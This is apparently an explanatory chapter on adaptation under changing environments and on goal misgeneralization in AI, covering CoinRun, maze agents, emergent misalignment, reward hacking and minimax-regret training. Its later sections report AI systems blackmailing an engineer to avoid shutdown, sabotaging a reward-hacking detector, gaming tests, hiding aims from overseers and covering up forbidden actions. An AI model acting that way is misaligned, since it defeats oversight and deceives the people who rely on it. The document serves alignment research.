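| | All seeds sprout | Half the seeds sprout |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds after a wet year | 400 | 250 |
| Seeds after a dry year that follows | 80 | 150 |
| Average of the two yearly growth factors | 2.1 | 1.55 |

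The plant whose seeds all sprout has the higher average growth factor, but its population shrinks over the two years while the cautious plant's grows. Growth multiplies from year to year, so one very bad year can cancel a very good one. The growth factors should therefore be compared by their geometric mean, here the square root of the two years' factors multiplied together, which is 0.89 for the plant whose seeds all sprout and 1.22 for the cautious plant. Under the strict definition in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, a bet-hedging strategy raises the geometric mean and lowers the ordinary average. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* argues that even the geometric mean is an incomplete guide to survival, particularly in small populations.

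Bet-hedging protects a population against individual bad years, but not against a change in how often they come. If only one year in ten is dry, the plant whose seeds all sprout ends the decade with about 23 times as many seeds as the cautious plant. If three years in four are dry, the cautious plant loses nearly half its seeds every four years, while a plant that lets only one seed in sixteen sprout would roughly maintain its numbers. Each level of caution suits a particular frequency of drought, and a few unusual years may not show whether that frequency has changed.

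### When it pays to copy one's elders

Learning can deal with changes that happen too quickly for genetic evolution to follow. According to *How learning can change the course of evolution*, individuals in rapidly changing environments adjust by learning, while natural selection makes their learning more efficient. But learning from experience takes time and can be dangerous, so people often copy others instead. Whether copying helps depends on how likely the copied behaviour is to be out of date.

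The anthropologist Alan Rogers explored this with a simple model in 1988. In an example with invented numbers, the right behaviour earns 100 points. Anyone can find it by learning from scratch, but this deducts 20 points. Copying a random member of the previous generation deducts nothing, but the copied behaviour may be wrong. Each generation, there is some chance that the environment changes and makes all earlier behaviour useless.

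If nearly everyone learns afresh, the first few copiers do better than the learners as long as that chance is below 20 per cent. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may be several generations old. Copying becomes less rewarding until copiers and learners both average 80 points. The share of learners at that stage depends on how fast the environment changes:

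| Chance of change each generation | Share of people who learn afresh |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 20% or more | 100% |

People average 80 points in every row, the same as if nobody copied. This is Rogers' paradox. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* states that social learning can spread "without increasing mean population fitness". The paradox is a problem for any argument that inherited customs must be useful to a group because its members keep passing them on. Copying can become common because it takes each person little effort, even if it leaves the group no better off.

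Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who pioneered the mathematical study of culture, modelled people who both learn for themselves and copy others. Each person gets an imperfect clue about which behaviour suits present conditions, follows it if it is clear enough, and otherwise copies. Selection favours more copying when the environment changes slowly and when the clues are poor. They later showed that culture can raise a population's average success if people learn for themselves when this is easy and copy when it is hard.

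People could also copy first and then check. In the example above, suppose everyone tests what they have copied and learns afresh only if it fails. With a 5 per cent chance of change, only one person in twenty has to learn afresh and lose 20 points. Before accounting for testing, the average rises from 80 to 99, so the population is better off as long as testing reduces each person's score by less than 19 points.

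This works only if people can tell when a copied behaviour has failed. Someone who tries an old fishing method knows by evening whether it still catches fish. A rule about lending may take decades to cause a crisis, and people may then disagree about whether the rule was to blame. Elders' advice about such rules is the hardest to check, and newcomers may keep following a rule long after it has stopped working.

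*Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reports simulations in which agents that copied others' beliefs did worse, in some conditions, than agents that learned alone. Selection for copying was strongest among agents with a moderate capacity to represent their environment, and it was stronger in more complex environments.

### The changes that past selection covers

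Past selection is a reason to trust a disposition only if the new change resembles earlier ones or is slow enough for selection to track. Tracking also requires continued selection and enough useful variation in the population. Whitman's two conditions for reaching an optimum, unlimited time and a stable environment, are stricter, because a population can survive for a long time with a disposition that is always somewhat out of date.

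It is hard to tell whether a new environment resembles the ones in which Hayek's learned rules developed. Parter and colleagues knew which goals had familiar parts because they had designed the goals, but nobody has a list of familiar parts for contract law. Its rules have survived many changes in what people buy and sell, so it is reasonable to expect them to work for a new kind of product in an ordinary shop. But they developed where courts or neighbours could usually find a person who cheated, so they may fail when the seller is anonymous and in a country whose courts won't act, even if the product and price are the same. To predict this, a buyer has to know why the rules worked before, and can't learn that just from how long they have lasted.

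## Goal misgeneralization in trained AI systems

Like a rule of contract, a trained AI system can have an excellent record for reasons that stop holding when its environment changes. In goal misgeneralization, training rewards the right behaviour and the system stays skilful in new situations, but it pursues something other than the intended goal. Most of the early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

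### How one record can fit two goals

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from the past choices of a customer, Alice. It gives every flight a score,

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night,

where night is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight, and it books the flight with the highest score. Alice dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, and the weights a = −1, b = −5 and c = −3 describe her tastes. The assistant happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2, which would suit someone who enjoys expensive night flights. The table applies both sets of weights to two of Alice's past choices and to an invented third choice.

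| Choice | Cost | Stops | Night | Score, Alice's weights | Score, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, first | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Past, second | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| New | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

In each past choice only one flight was non-stop, and both sets of weights ranked it first. The new choice is between two non-stop flights, and the learned weights rank the expensive night flight higher. The assistant has learned a proxy goal, which leads to nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

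Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for any learning system. It occurs in a new environment when the system has the capabilities to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one. A system is capable of a task if people could tune it to do the task well, for example by changing the prompt, much faster than they could train it from scratch. Its behaviour fits a goal if an observer can view the system as performing well at that goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally.

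A system that has lost its competence fails differently. If a change in how airlines list flights made the assistant book at random, Alice would get poor flights, but not consistently the worst ones for her.

A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from goal misgeneralization. Suppose the designers reward the assistant for every booking, and it books trips that Alice never asked for. The fault lies in the reward, which encourages those bookings. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system with this problem still scores highly on its reward function, whereas a system whose goal has misgeneralized scores badly on the function that trained it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both problems can occur together.

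It can be hard to tell whether a system has misgeneralized its goal or was trained on the wrong signal. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it had seen few harmful requests in training, so "give an informative answer" worked as a proxy for the intended goal. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the training signal itself was wrong.

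A deceptive system would have a wrong goal and would behave well in training because it had worked out that its operators might otherwise shut it down. Shah and colleagues treat this as the most dangerous possible form of goal misgeneralization, since good behaviour in training would be no evidence against it. The flight assistant isn't deceptive, because it has only three weights and no information about what Alice would do if she disliked its bookings.

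### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the failure, which they originally called "objective robustness failure". The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

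The agents still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The reward had been correct throughout, since agents received points only for the coin. However, running to the right had earned the same points in training and was apparently easier to learn.

Raw success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that pays no attention to the coin will often run into it. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with similar training got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that ignored it completely would have, so the coin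 may have had a slight influence on them.

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of levels with a randomly placed coin, and found that 2 per cent was enough to greatly reduce the failure. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Their results average ten training runs, each with 1,000 test episodes.

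Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, these agents still went to that corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, even though the proxy was no longer perfect.

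Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. The training environment must be varied enough to produce skills that still work when the environment changes, and it must contain a proxy that correlates with the reward in training but diverges from it later. Most real tasks meet both conditions, but goal misgeneralization doesn't always follow, because it also depends on the learning method's inductive biases, its tendencies to settle on some solutions over others that do equally well in training. Langosco and colleagues expect these biases to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback.

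An experiment with keys and chests shows how frequent feedback can lead an agent to pursue a proxy for its intended goal. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

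In one experiment, it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake. The researchers rewarded it for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training reward was consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so the choice was a mistake only if the designers wanted lines. Whether a goal has misgeneralized depends partly on what the designers intended beyond the cases they rewarded.

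### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that another team had built to learn by watching others. The agent had to visit five coloured spheres in an order it could not see, gaining points for each correct visit and losing points for each wrong one. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone. Its training never rewarded following, though it did include predicting where the partner was.

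In the test, the researchers replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next. They ran 100 trials with each kind of partner. The agent kept following the bad partner and did far worse than a random policy. It could have detected the problem because its observations included the points it had just lost. It copied without checking, which is the weakness of pure copiers in Rogers' model of social learning.

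The researchers also turned the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent, but this did little harm to its score, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 points or 1. With the bad partner it did worse, because it steered skilfully around every obstacle and so kept reaching spheres that lost it points.

An agent's own success can also create the new environment. In another of their experiments, an agent on a small grid gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it without a shield. A shield destroyed the monster that ran into it. Agents trained in episodes of 25 steps almost always had monsters around, so they learned to put shields first. In a test of 200 steps, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields they no longer needed, and so missed apples. Agents trained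 in episodes of 100 steps had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained for the full 200.

Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples show that it can happen but are weak evidence of how common it is. The agent with the bad partner is better evidence of that, because nobody designed it to fail.

### A wrong goal or only a habit

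A critic could say that the CoinRun agent had only a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles, not a goal, and that this habit stopped earning points. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) similarly distinguishes learning a shortcut reward function, which amounts to a wrong goal, from learning a shortcut policy, which is a way of acting that happened to work.

Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test. Let τ be the path that a system takes through its environment. One explanation of the path is that the system was trying to reach some goal, and p_agt(τ) is the probability of the path averaged over many possible goals. The other explanation is that the system was applying a fixed rule to what it observed, and p_dev(τ) is the average over many possible rules. A goal has misgeneralized if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the system's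 paths,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

On a 20-by-20 grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9 per cent that a goal-directed system had produced the paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorised route, the probability was about 7 per cent.

The test worked, but on easy cases. The researchers generated the paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents, and the rules they compared with goals could respond only to the square directly ahead. A rule that could use the system's position on the grid might have explained the efficient paths about as well as a goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a sensible list of goals and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

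A second CoinRun experiment tested whether the agent was heading for the wall that had always been next to the coin. The researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept going right. This rules out the wall as a goal, but the result fits both a habit of running right and a goal of getting as far right as possible.

A researcher could separate the habit from the goal by putting the agent where it had to go left first in order to get further right. An agent with the goal should learn or find the detour, while an agent with only the habit would push against the obstacle. *CoinRun* reports something close to this. In one level, an agent with standard training stayed stuck, while another agent, trained with a method meant to correct its goal, turned back from the same place and collected the coin. The cheese-seeking agent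 more plausibly has a goal, because a route through an unfamiliar maze to its top right corner can require turns in every direction, and a simple habit of moving up and right wouldn't get it there reliably.

Different parts of a system that seems to have one goal may point to different goals. The CoinRun agent had one component that chose actions and another that estimated how many points would follow. The estimates were highest when the agent was just short of the wall, but the component that chose actions moved the agent past it. The two components therefore pointed to different goals, neither of which was the coin.

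Capabilities and goals can also be hard to separate. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that set their own targets and then plan how to reach them. It calls the distinction a sensible abstraction from a behavioural standpoint, but such an agent has to judge whether a target is reachable, and that judgement is a capability. An agent that heads for a place it can't reach has chosen a bad target because it misunderstands its environment.

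Whether a system is described as having a habit or a goal makes a practical difference when its usual way of acting no longer works. Blocking the usual action may be enough to stop a system that has only a habit, but one with a goal may find another way to achieve it. When a system has only one simple response available, both descriptions lead to the same predictions, and calling the behavior a habit assumes less.

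### The same failure in language models

Shah and colleagues found a simple case in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3. In each example, the computer asked for the value of each unknown before answering. They also instructed Gopher to answer once it had all the values. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering, which seems more like a habit than a goal.

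*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a closer counterpart to the coin. Researchers trained a language model on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every training label was right, but the model learned to choose the position instead of the correct content. Its behaviour also changed on kinds of data absent from its training.

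People can see the mistake when an agent runs past a coin, but a language model may give plausible reasons for its answer that leave out the actual cause. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's examples so that the answer was always A. Models then argued for A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. More recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can help show what influenced the answer. Young (2026) gave such models misleading hints. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint but its answer did not. The reverse happened in 0.5 per cent.

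### Narrow training with broad effects

The CoinRun agent failed because it learned too narrow a lesson from its training, but language models can also learn one that is far too broad. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant responding to coding requests with code that contained security flaws, without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

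The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it. The model had apparently learned something about the assistant in the examples, who harms people without telling them, and applied it elsewhere. Other researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with different training data. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists training sets of harmful advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences and reward hacking.

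Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is calculated. For example, a model might make a program quit before running the tests that would reveal its errors. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on real programming tasks where the tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In half of its responses to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included plans to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

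Safety training on ordinary conversations made this model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved in tasks that used tools. Telling it during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 per cent. As with the request for a security class, the same action led to much less misconduct of other kinds when the context made it permissible.

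The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes this as a progression in which a model may first exploit a weakness in one task, then learn a more general way of pursuing whatever an evaluator can be made to reward. The survey says this happens in some cases, and the experiments don't support a stronger claim. Four in five of GPT-4o's answers to the selected questions were still acceptable.

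These results fit the definition of goal misgeneralization only loosely, because the training signal was flawed in both cases. Betley and colleagues deliberately trained their model to do something harmful, and the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used rewarded cheating. But neither signal rewarded sabotage or hostility to humans, so the models reached those behaviors by generalizing. The reward-hacking case therefore combines both problems that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* distinguishes. The model learned to cheat from a flawed reward, and what it learned then carried over to situations where the reward had never applied.

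### Whether good dispositions carry over

If harmful lessons can spread beyond their training cases, good ones might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas, involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Sizes in the table are in tokens, the pieces of words that language models process.

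| Extra training | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, with good actions and ethical reasons | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right action in nearly the same situation had little effect, but adding explanations of why the action was right had a large effect. Examples in which the model advised a human facing the dilemma were more efficient still, even though the model did not face the dilemma itself.

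The difference also appeared in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of misconduct than the three dilemmas. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, had trained on cases like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the newer training. Training on cases like the test also made the test less able to detect a problem that was still there.

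The experiment doesn't establish that distant examples teach better than close ones. Before the advice was used in training, Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no extra training, so most of the benefit came from the quality of the responses. To test whether distance also matters, the researchers would have to rewrite the responses to test-like cases just as carefully and compare the two sets of examples on the audits.

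It also helped to train models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behaved admirably, though these too were unlike the test. In one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and in others the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think the bad behaviour occurs because, when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model reverts to dispositions it learned from the mass of text it first trained on, including science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a different name, which supports this view.

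In the same month, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported a related method in which models, before the rest of their alignment training, learn the content of the document that describes how they should behave. This also improved how that training generalized. Both results come from a company studying its own models. Kutasov and colleagues note that they worked mainly with small and medium-sized models, don't fully understand why their methods work, and don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking where the training environment encourages it.

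Models have also misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The models may have had good dispositions that failed to carry over, or a flawed reward may have taught them to act this way. Researchers can't tell which from the incidents alone. They have to find out why a model acted as it did, and Lindsey's team at Anthropic has recently put considerable effort into this.

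Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. This makes poor generalization harder to notice, because a model that behaves well for the wrong reason may not write that reason down. His team is working on tools that examine a model's internal activity directly. For a system like the flight assistant, that would mean reading the three weights before Alice has to choose between two non-stop flights.

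## When robustness to a new environment can be proved

In every one of Alice's past choices, two different sets of weights ranked the same flight first. Training the assistant on those choices a thousand more times would not have helped, because both sets would have scored perfectly each time. A good training record alone therefore can't show that a system is robust, meaning that it will keep performing well by a stated standard across a stated range of environments. Researchers have proved what else a developer needs, though their proofs apply to idealised training.

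### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem as a lemma. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. They call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are best for both under all the training conditions. They then suppose that, somewhere outside training, every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly by the first. A training method that could produce any system that performs perfectly in training could therefore produce one that pursues the second goal elsewhere.

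The proof uses a system that understands its environment perfectly and always does what is best for the wrong goal. In training, the same actions are also best for the right goal, so the system earns the highest possible reward and the training method has no basis for changing it. Outside training, the system pursues the wrong goal just as skilfully.

The lemma shows only that this can happen. A real training method's inductive biases might favour the intended goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attempt to predict the outcome from an agent's training history. Its researchers train agents to seek one object, or two different objects in successive stages, then offer them a pair of objects and record which one they choose. A developer could also examine more than behaviour, such as a model's internal activity. The lemma doesn't cover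 a training method that can tell the two systems apart in this way.

Friedl and colleagues are mainly interested in training AI systems to report honestly on matters that people can't check. Suppose an engineer labels computer programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the programs used in training. A system that learns to say whether a program is correct earns the same reward as one that learns to predict what the engineer will say. They differ only when a fault is too subtle for the engineer to notice, in which case the first system reports the fault and the second calls the program correct. If the training method doesn't favour either system, it may produce the second, even though all its feedback was right.

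Predictable mistakes in training do more harm than random ones. If the engineer regularly misses a certain kind of fault, a system earns the most reward by missing it too. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, every system that performs perfectly by such feedback is dishonest. When the mistakes are random, a system can't learn to predict them, so it may still do best by saying what it believes.

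### Levels that separate the goals

Training can separate two goals only if it includes situations where they require different actions. In the coin experiment, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of levels was enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues ask what happens when such situations are rarer, and whether training can find them automatically. Their main example is a version of Langosco and colleagues' cheese maze. The agent is a simulated mouse, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, and reaching that corner is the proxy goal.

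Each layout of the maze is a level. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the mouse does equally well pursuing either goal. A level where walls completely surround the cheese is also non-distinguishing, because no policy can reach the cheese and so all policies score the same on the intended goal.

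A level is distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short of the best possible score on the true goal by more than a chosen amount, C. For example, if the true goal is to reach the cheese and the proxy goal is to reach the corner, a mouse in a maze with the cheese in the middle could go to the corner, stay there and score nothing.

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return, where return is the total reward a policy earns in a level, with later rewards counting for less. No real training reaches the maximum exactly, so let ε be the allowed shortfall. Returns are scaled from 0 to 1, and distinguishing levels make up a share α of training levels and β of deployment levels. By the first theorem, if α is at most ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy goal perfectly in deployment, and falls short of the best average return there by more than βC.

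Suppose that 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing and training tolerates an average shortfall of 0.02. A policy that always heads for the corner matches the best policy in 99 per cent of levels and loses at most 1 in each of the others. Its average shortfall is at most 0.01, so it can pass training. If 90 per cent of deployment levels are distinguishing, and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each of them, its average shortfall in deployment is more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

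Adding distinguishing levels to training helps. With these numbers, the corner-seeking policy fails once those levels make up 2.5 per cent of the total, because 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02. But a policy that sought the cheese in half of them and the corner in the other half could still pass at 4 per cent. A developer who sees only a good average can't tell whether the remaining losses are scattered or all come from one kind of situation.

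### Training against the worst case

The alternative is to train on the levels where the policy does worst compared with what was possible. Regret measures this gap:

regret = best possible return in the level − the policy's return in the level.

An adversary, a program that selects training levels, searches for those with the highest regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary selects levels with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. The aim is to find the minimax regret policy, the one whose highest regret is as low as possible.

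The second theorem is that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable falls short of the best average return by at most ε, on any mix of the available levels. The mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is best in every level, and the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, so its average regret is at most 0.02 on any mix. In the example, it falls short by at most 0.02 in deployment, however common distinguishing levels are there, while the corner-seeking policy fell short by more than 0.72.

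Conversely, any policy that comes within ε of the best average return on every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the lowest worst-case regret. Another training method might happen to find such a policy, but that policy would still have low worst-case regret.

An imperfect adversary weakens the guarantee only gradually. If the levels it selects have up to 0.05 less regret than the highest-regret levels, the maximum shortfall in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.07.

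Regret works better here than the lowest return as a measure of the worst case. An adversary that only tries to lower scores can select mazes where the mouse can't reach the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing from them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this, in most runs about 80 per cent of the adversary's levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary training levels. The mouse didn't even learn to find cheese in the corner. An unsolvable level has no regret, because no policy could have done better. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) adds that very easy levels have little regret either, so an adversary that seeks regret tends to select levels that are difficult but solvable.

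Hidden information is a more serious problem. Suppose some levels have cheese behind one of two closed doors, and the mouse can open only one. The best it can do is choose at random, which earns 0.5 on average, whereas a mouse that knew the right door would earn 1. No policy can get its worst-case regret below 0.5, so training need not reduce the mouse's regret below 0.5 in ordinary mazes either. The largest shortfall the guarantee allows in those mazes rises from 0.02 to 0.52. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined rule that would keep reducing regret in other levels after the worst case has stopped improving.

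### What happened in the mazes

The researchers tested these ideas in three simulated mazes, each 13 squares by 13. The last column of the table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training produced the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
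| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Ordinary training drew levels at random from a fixed mix. When distinguishing levels were rarer than this, the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels but effectively pursued the proxy goal in distinguishing ones, so they had misgeneralized their goals.

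The researchers compared this with two methods based on regret. One kept a store of 4,096 high-regret levels and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The other also edited the stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, so that one distinguishing level could produce many similar ones. Both methods need a value for the best possible return in a level. The researchers either calculated it exactly, which is feasible in a small maze, or used the highest return the agent had achieved there.

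When the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method produced the intended goal even when only 1 per cent of training levels were distinguishing. The editing method with exact regret was robust in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training gave less protection than most regret-based methods gave within 200 million steps. But the regret-based methods took about twice as long to run for the same number of training steps, because measuring regret required playing extra levels.

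Each method also failed when distinguishing levels became too rare. The best method failed only when there were none, because its edits could copy distinguishing levels but not create them. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the numbers of keys and chests, it could find distinguishing levels even when it started with none.

In the keys-and-chests maze, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Distinguishing levels had only three chests, so the agent rarely scored high by chance. Because its best past score was low, the estimated regret was also low, and the adversary skipped the levels the agent most needed. In the corner maze, some agents had blind spots, squares where they failed to reach the cheese even though they could reach it in most other places.

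Another experiment shows how much the learning method's biases matter. In the dish maze, the agent's input normally gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the input gave each position once, even ordinary training was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels. The repetition made ordinary training much more likely to produce the proxy goal, but had little effect on the regret-based methods.

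### What the guarantee assumes

The second theorem covers every mix of levels that the adversary can select, but no others. In the corner maze, it covers any position of the cheese on the grid, but not a trap that looks like cheese. The circuits that evolved under varied goals had a similar limit, since their history helped them only with goals that contained some familiar parts. To use the theorem, a developer has to argue on other grounds that deployment falls within the range of situations searched.

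Training must also be able to find the distinguishing cases. The developer doesn't have to guess the proxy goal in advance, because the adversary looks for regret whatever its cause. But calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best policy. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) explains that this is infeasible in complex environments, so practical methods use rough substitutes. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) works on improving them. It also states that, under certain conditions on the reward, the agent can solve every solvable level if neither it nor the adversary can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training might reach that point, but this guarantee doesn't show that it will.

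Finding the cases late may not undo everything a system has already learned. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* reports that further, unbiased training reversed the shift in behaviour unevenly in models that had learned to choose option A.

The reward must also be correct in the distinguishing cases, and this may be the hardest condition to meet. In the engineer's case, the distinguishing programs are the ones with faults the engineer can't see. A system that reports such a fault scores 0, while calling the program correct would score 1, so the honest answer appears to have a regret of 1. An adversary that could select these programs would find them and train the system to stop reporting the faults. Minimax regret would then make the problem worse, because it makes a system robust by the standard the reward measures.

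A small average shortfall can also hide a serious risk. A shortfall of 0.02 could mean that the mouse always arrives slightly late, or that it fails completely one time in fifty. Neither matters much when only cheese is at stake. If the system controlled a power station, the developer would have to score a disaster as far worse than a delay, and might need a much smaller ε.

### What a robust agent must know

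Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well enough to a large set of shifts in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Such a model gives the probabilities of events and predicts how those probabilities would change if someone intervened.

An invented example shows how an agent's choices can reveal what it knows. An agent guesses whether a lamp in another room is on and earns a point if it is right. Left alone, the lamp is on 20 per cent of the time. Researchers force it on in a share q of the rounds and tell the agent what q is. The chance that the lamp is on is then

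q + (1 − q) × 0.2.

This reaches one half when q is 0.375, so an agent that always makes the best guess will change its guess from "off" to "on" at that point. Someone who knows how the agent earns points can calculate the 20 per cent from that point alone.

The researchers then hold a wall switch in the up position and repeat the test. If the agent's guess now changes at a different value of q, the switch affects the lamp. Ordinary records might show that the switch is usually up when the lamp is on, but they would look the same if the lamp controlled the switch. So an agent that knew only the records wouldn't know what to guess after someone moved the switch by hand.

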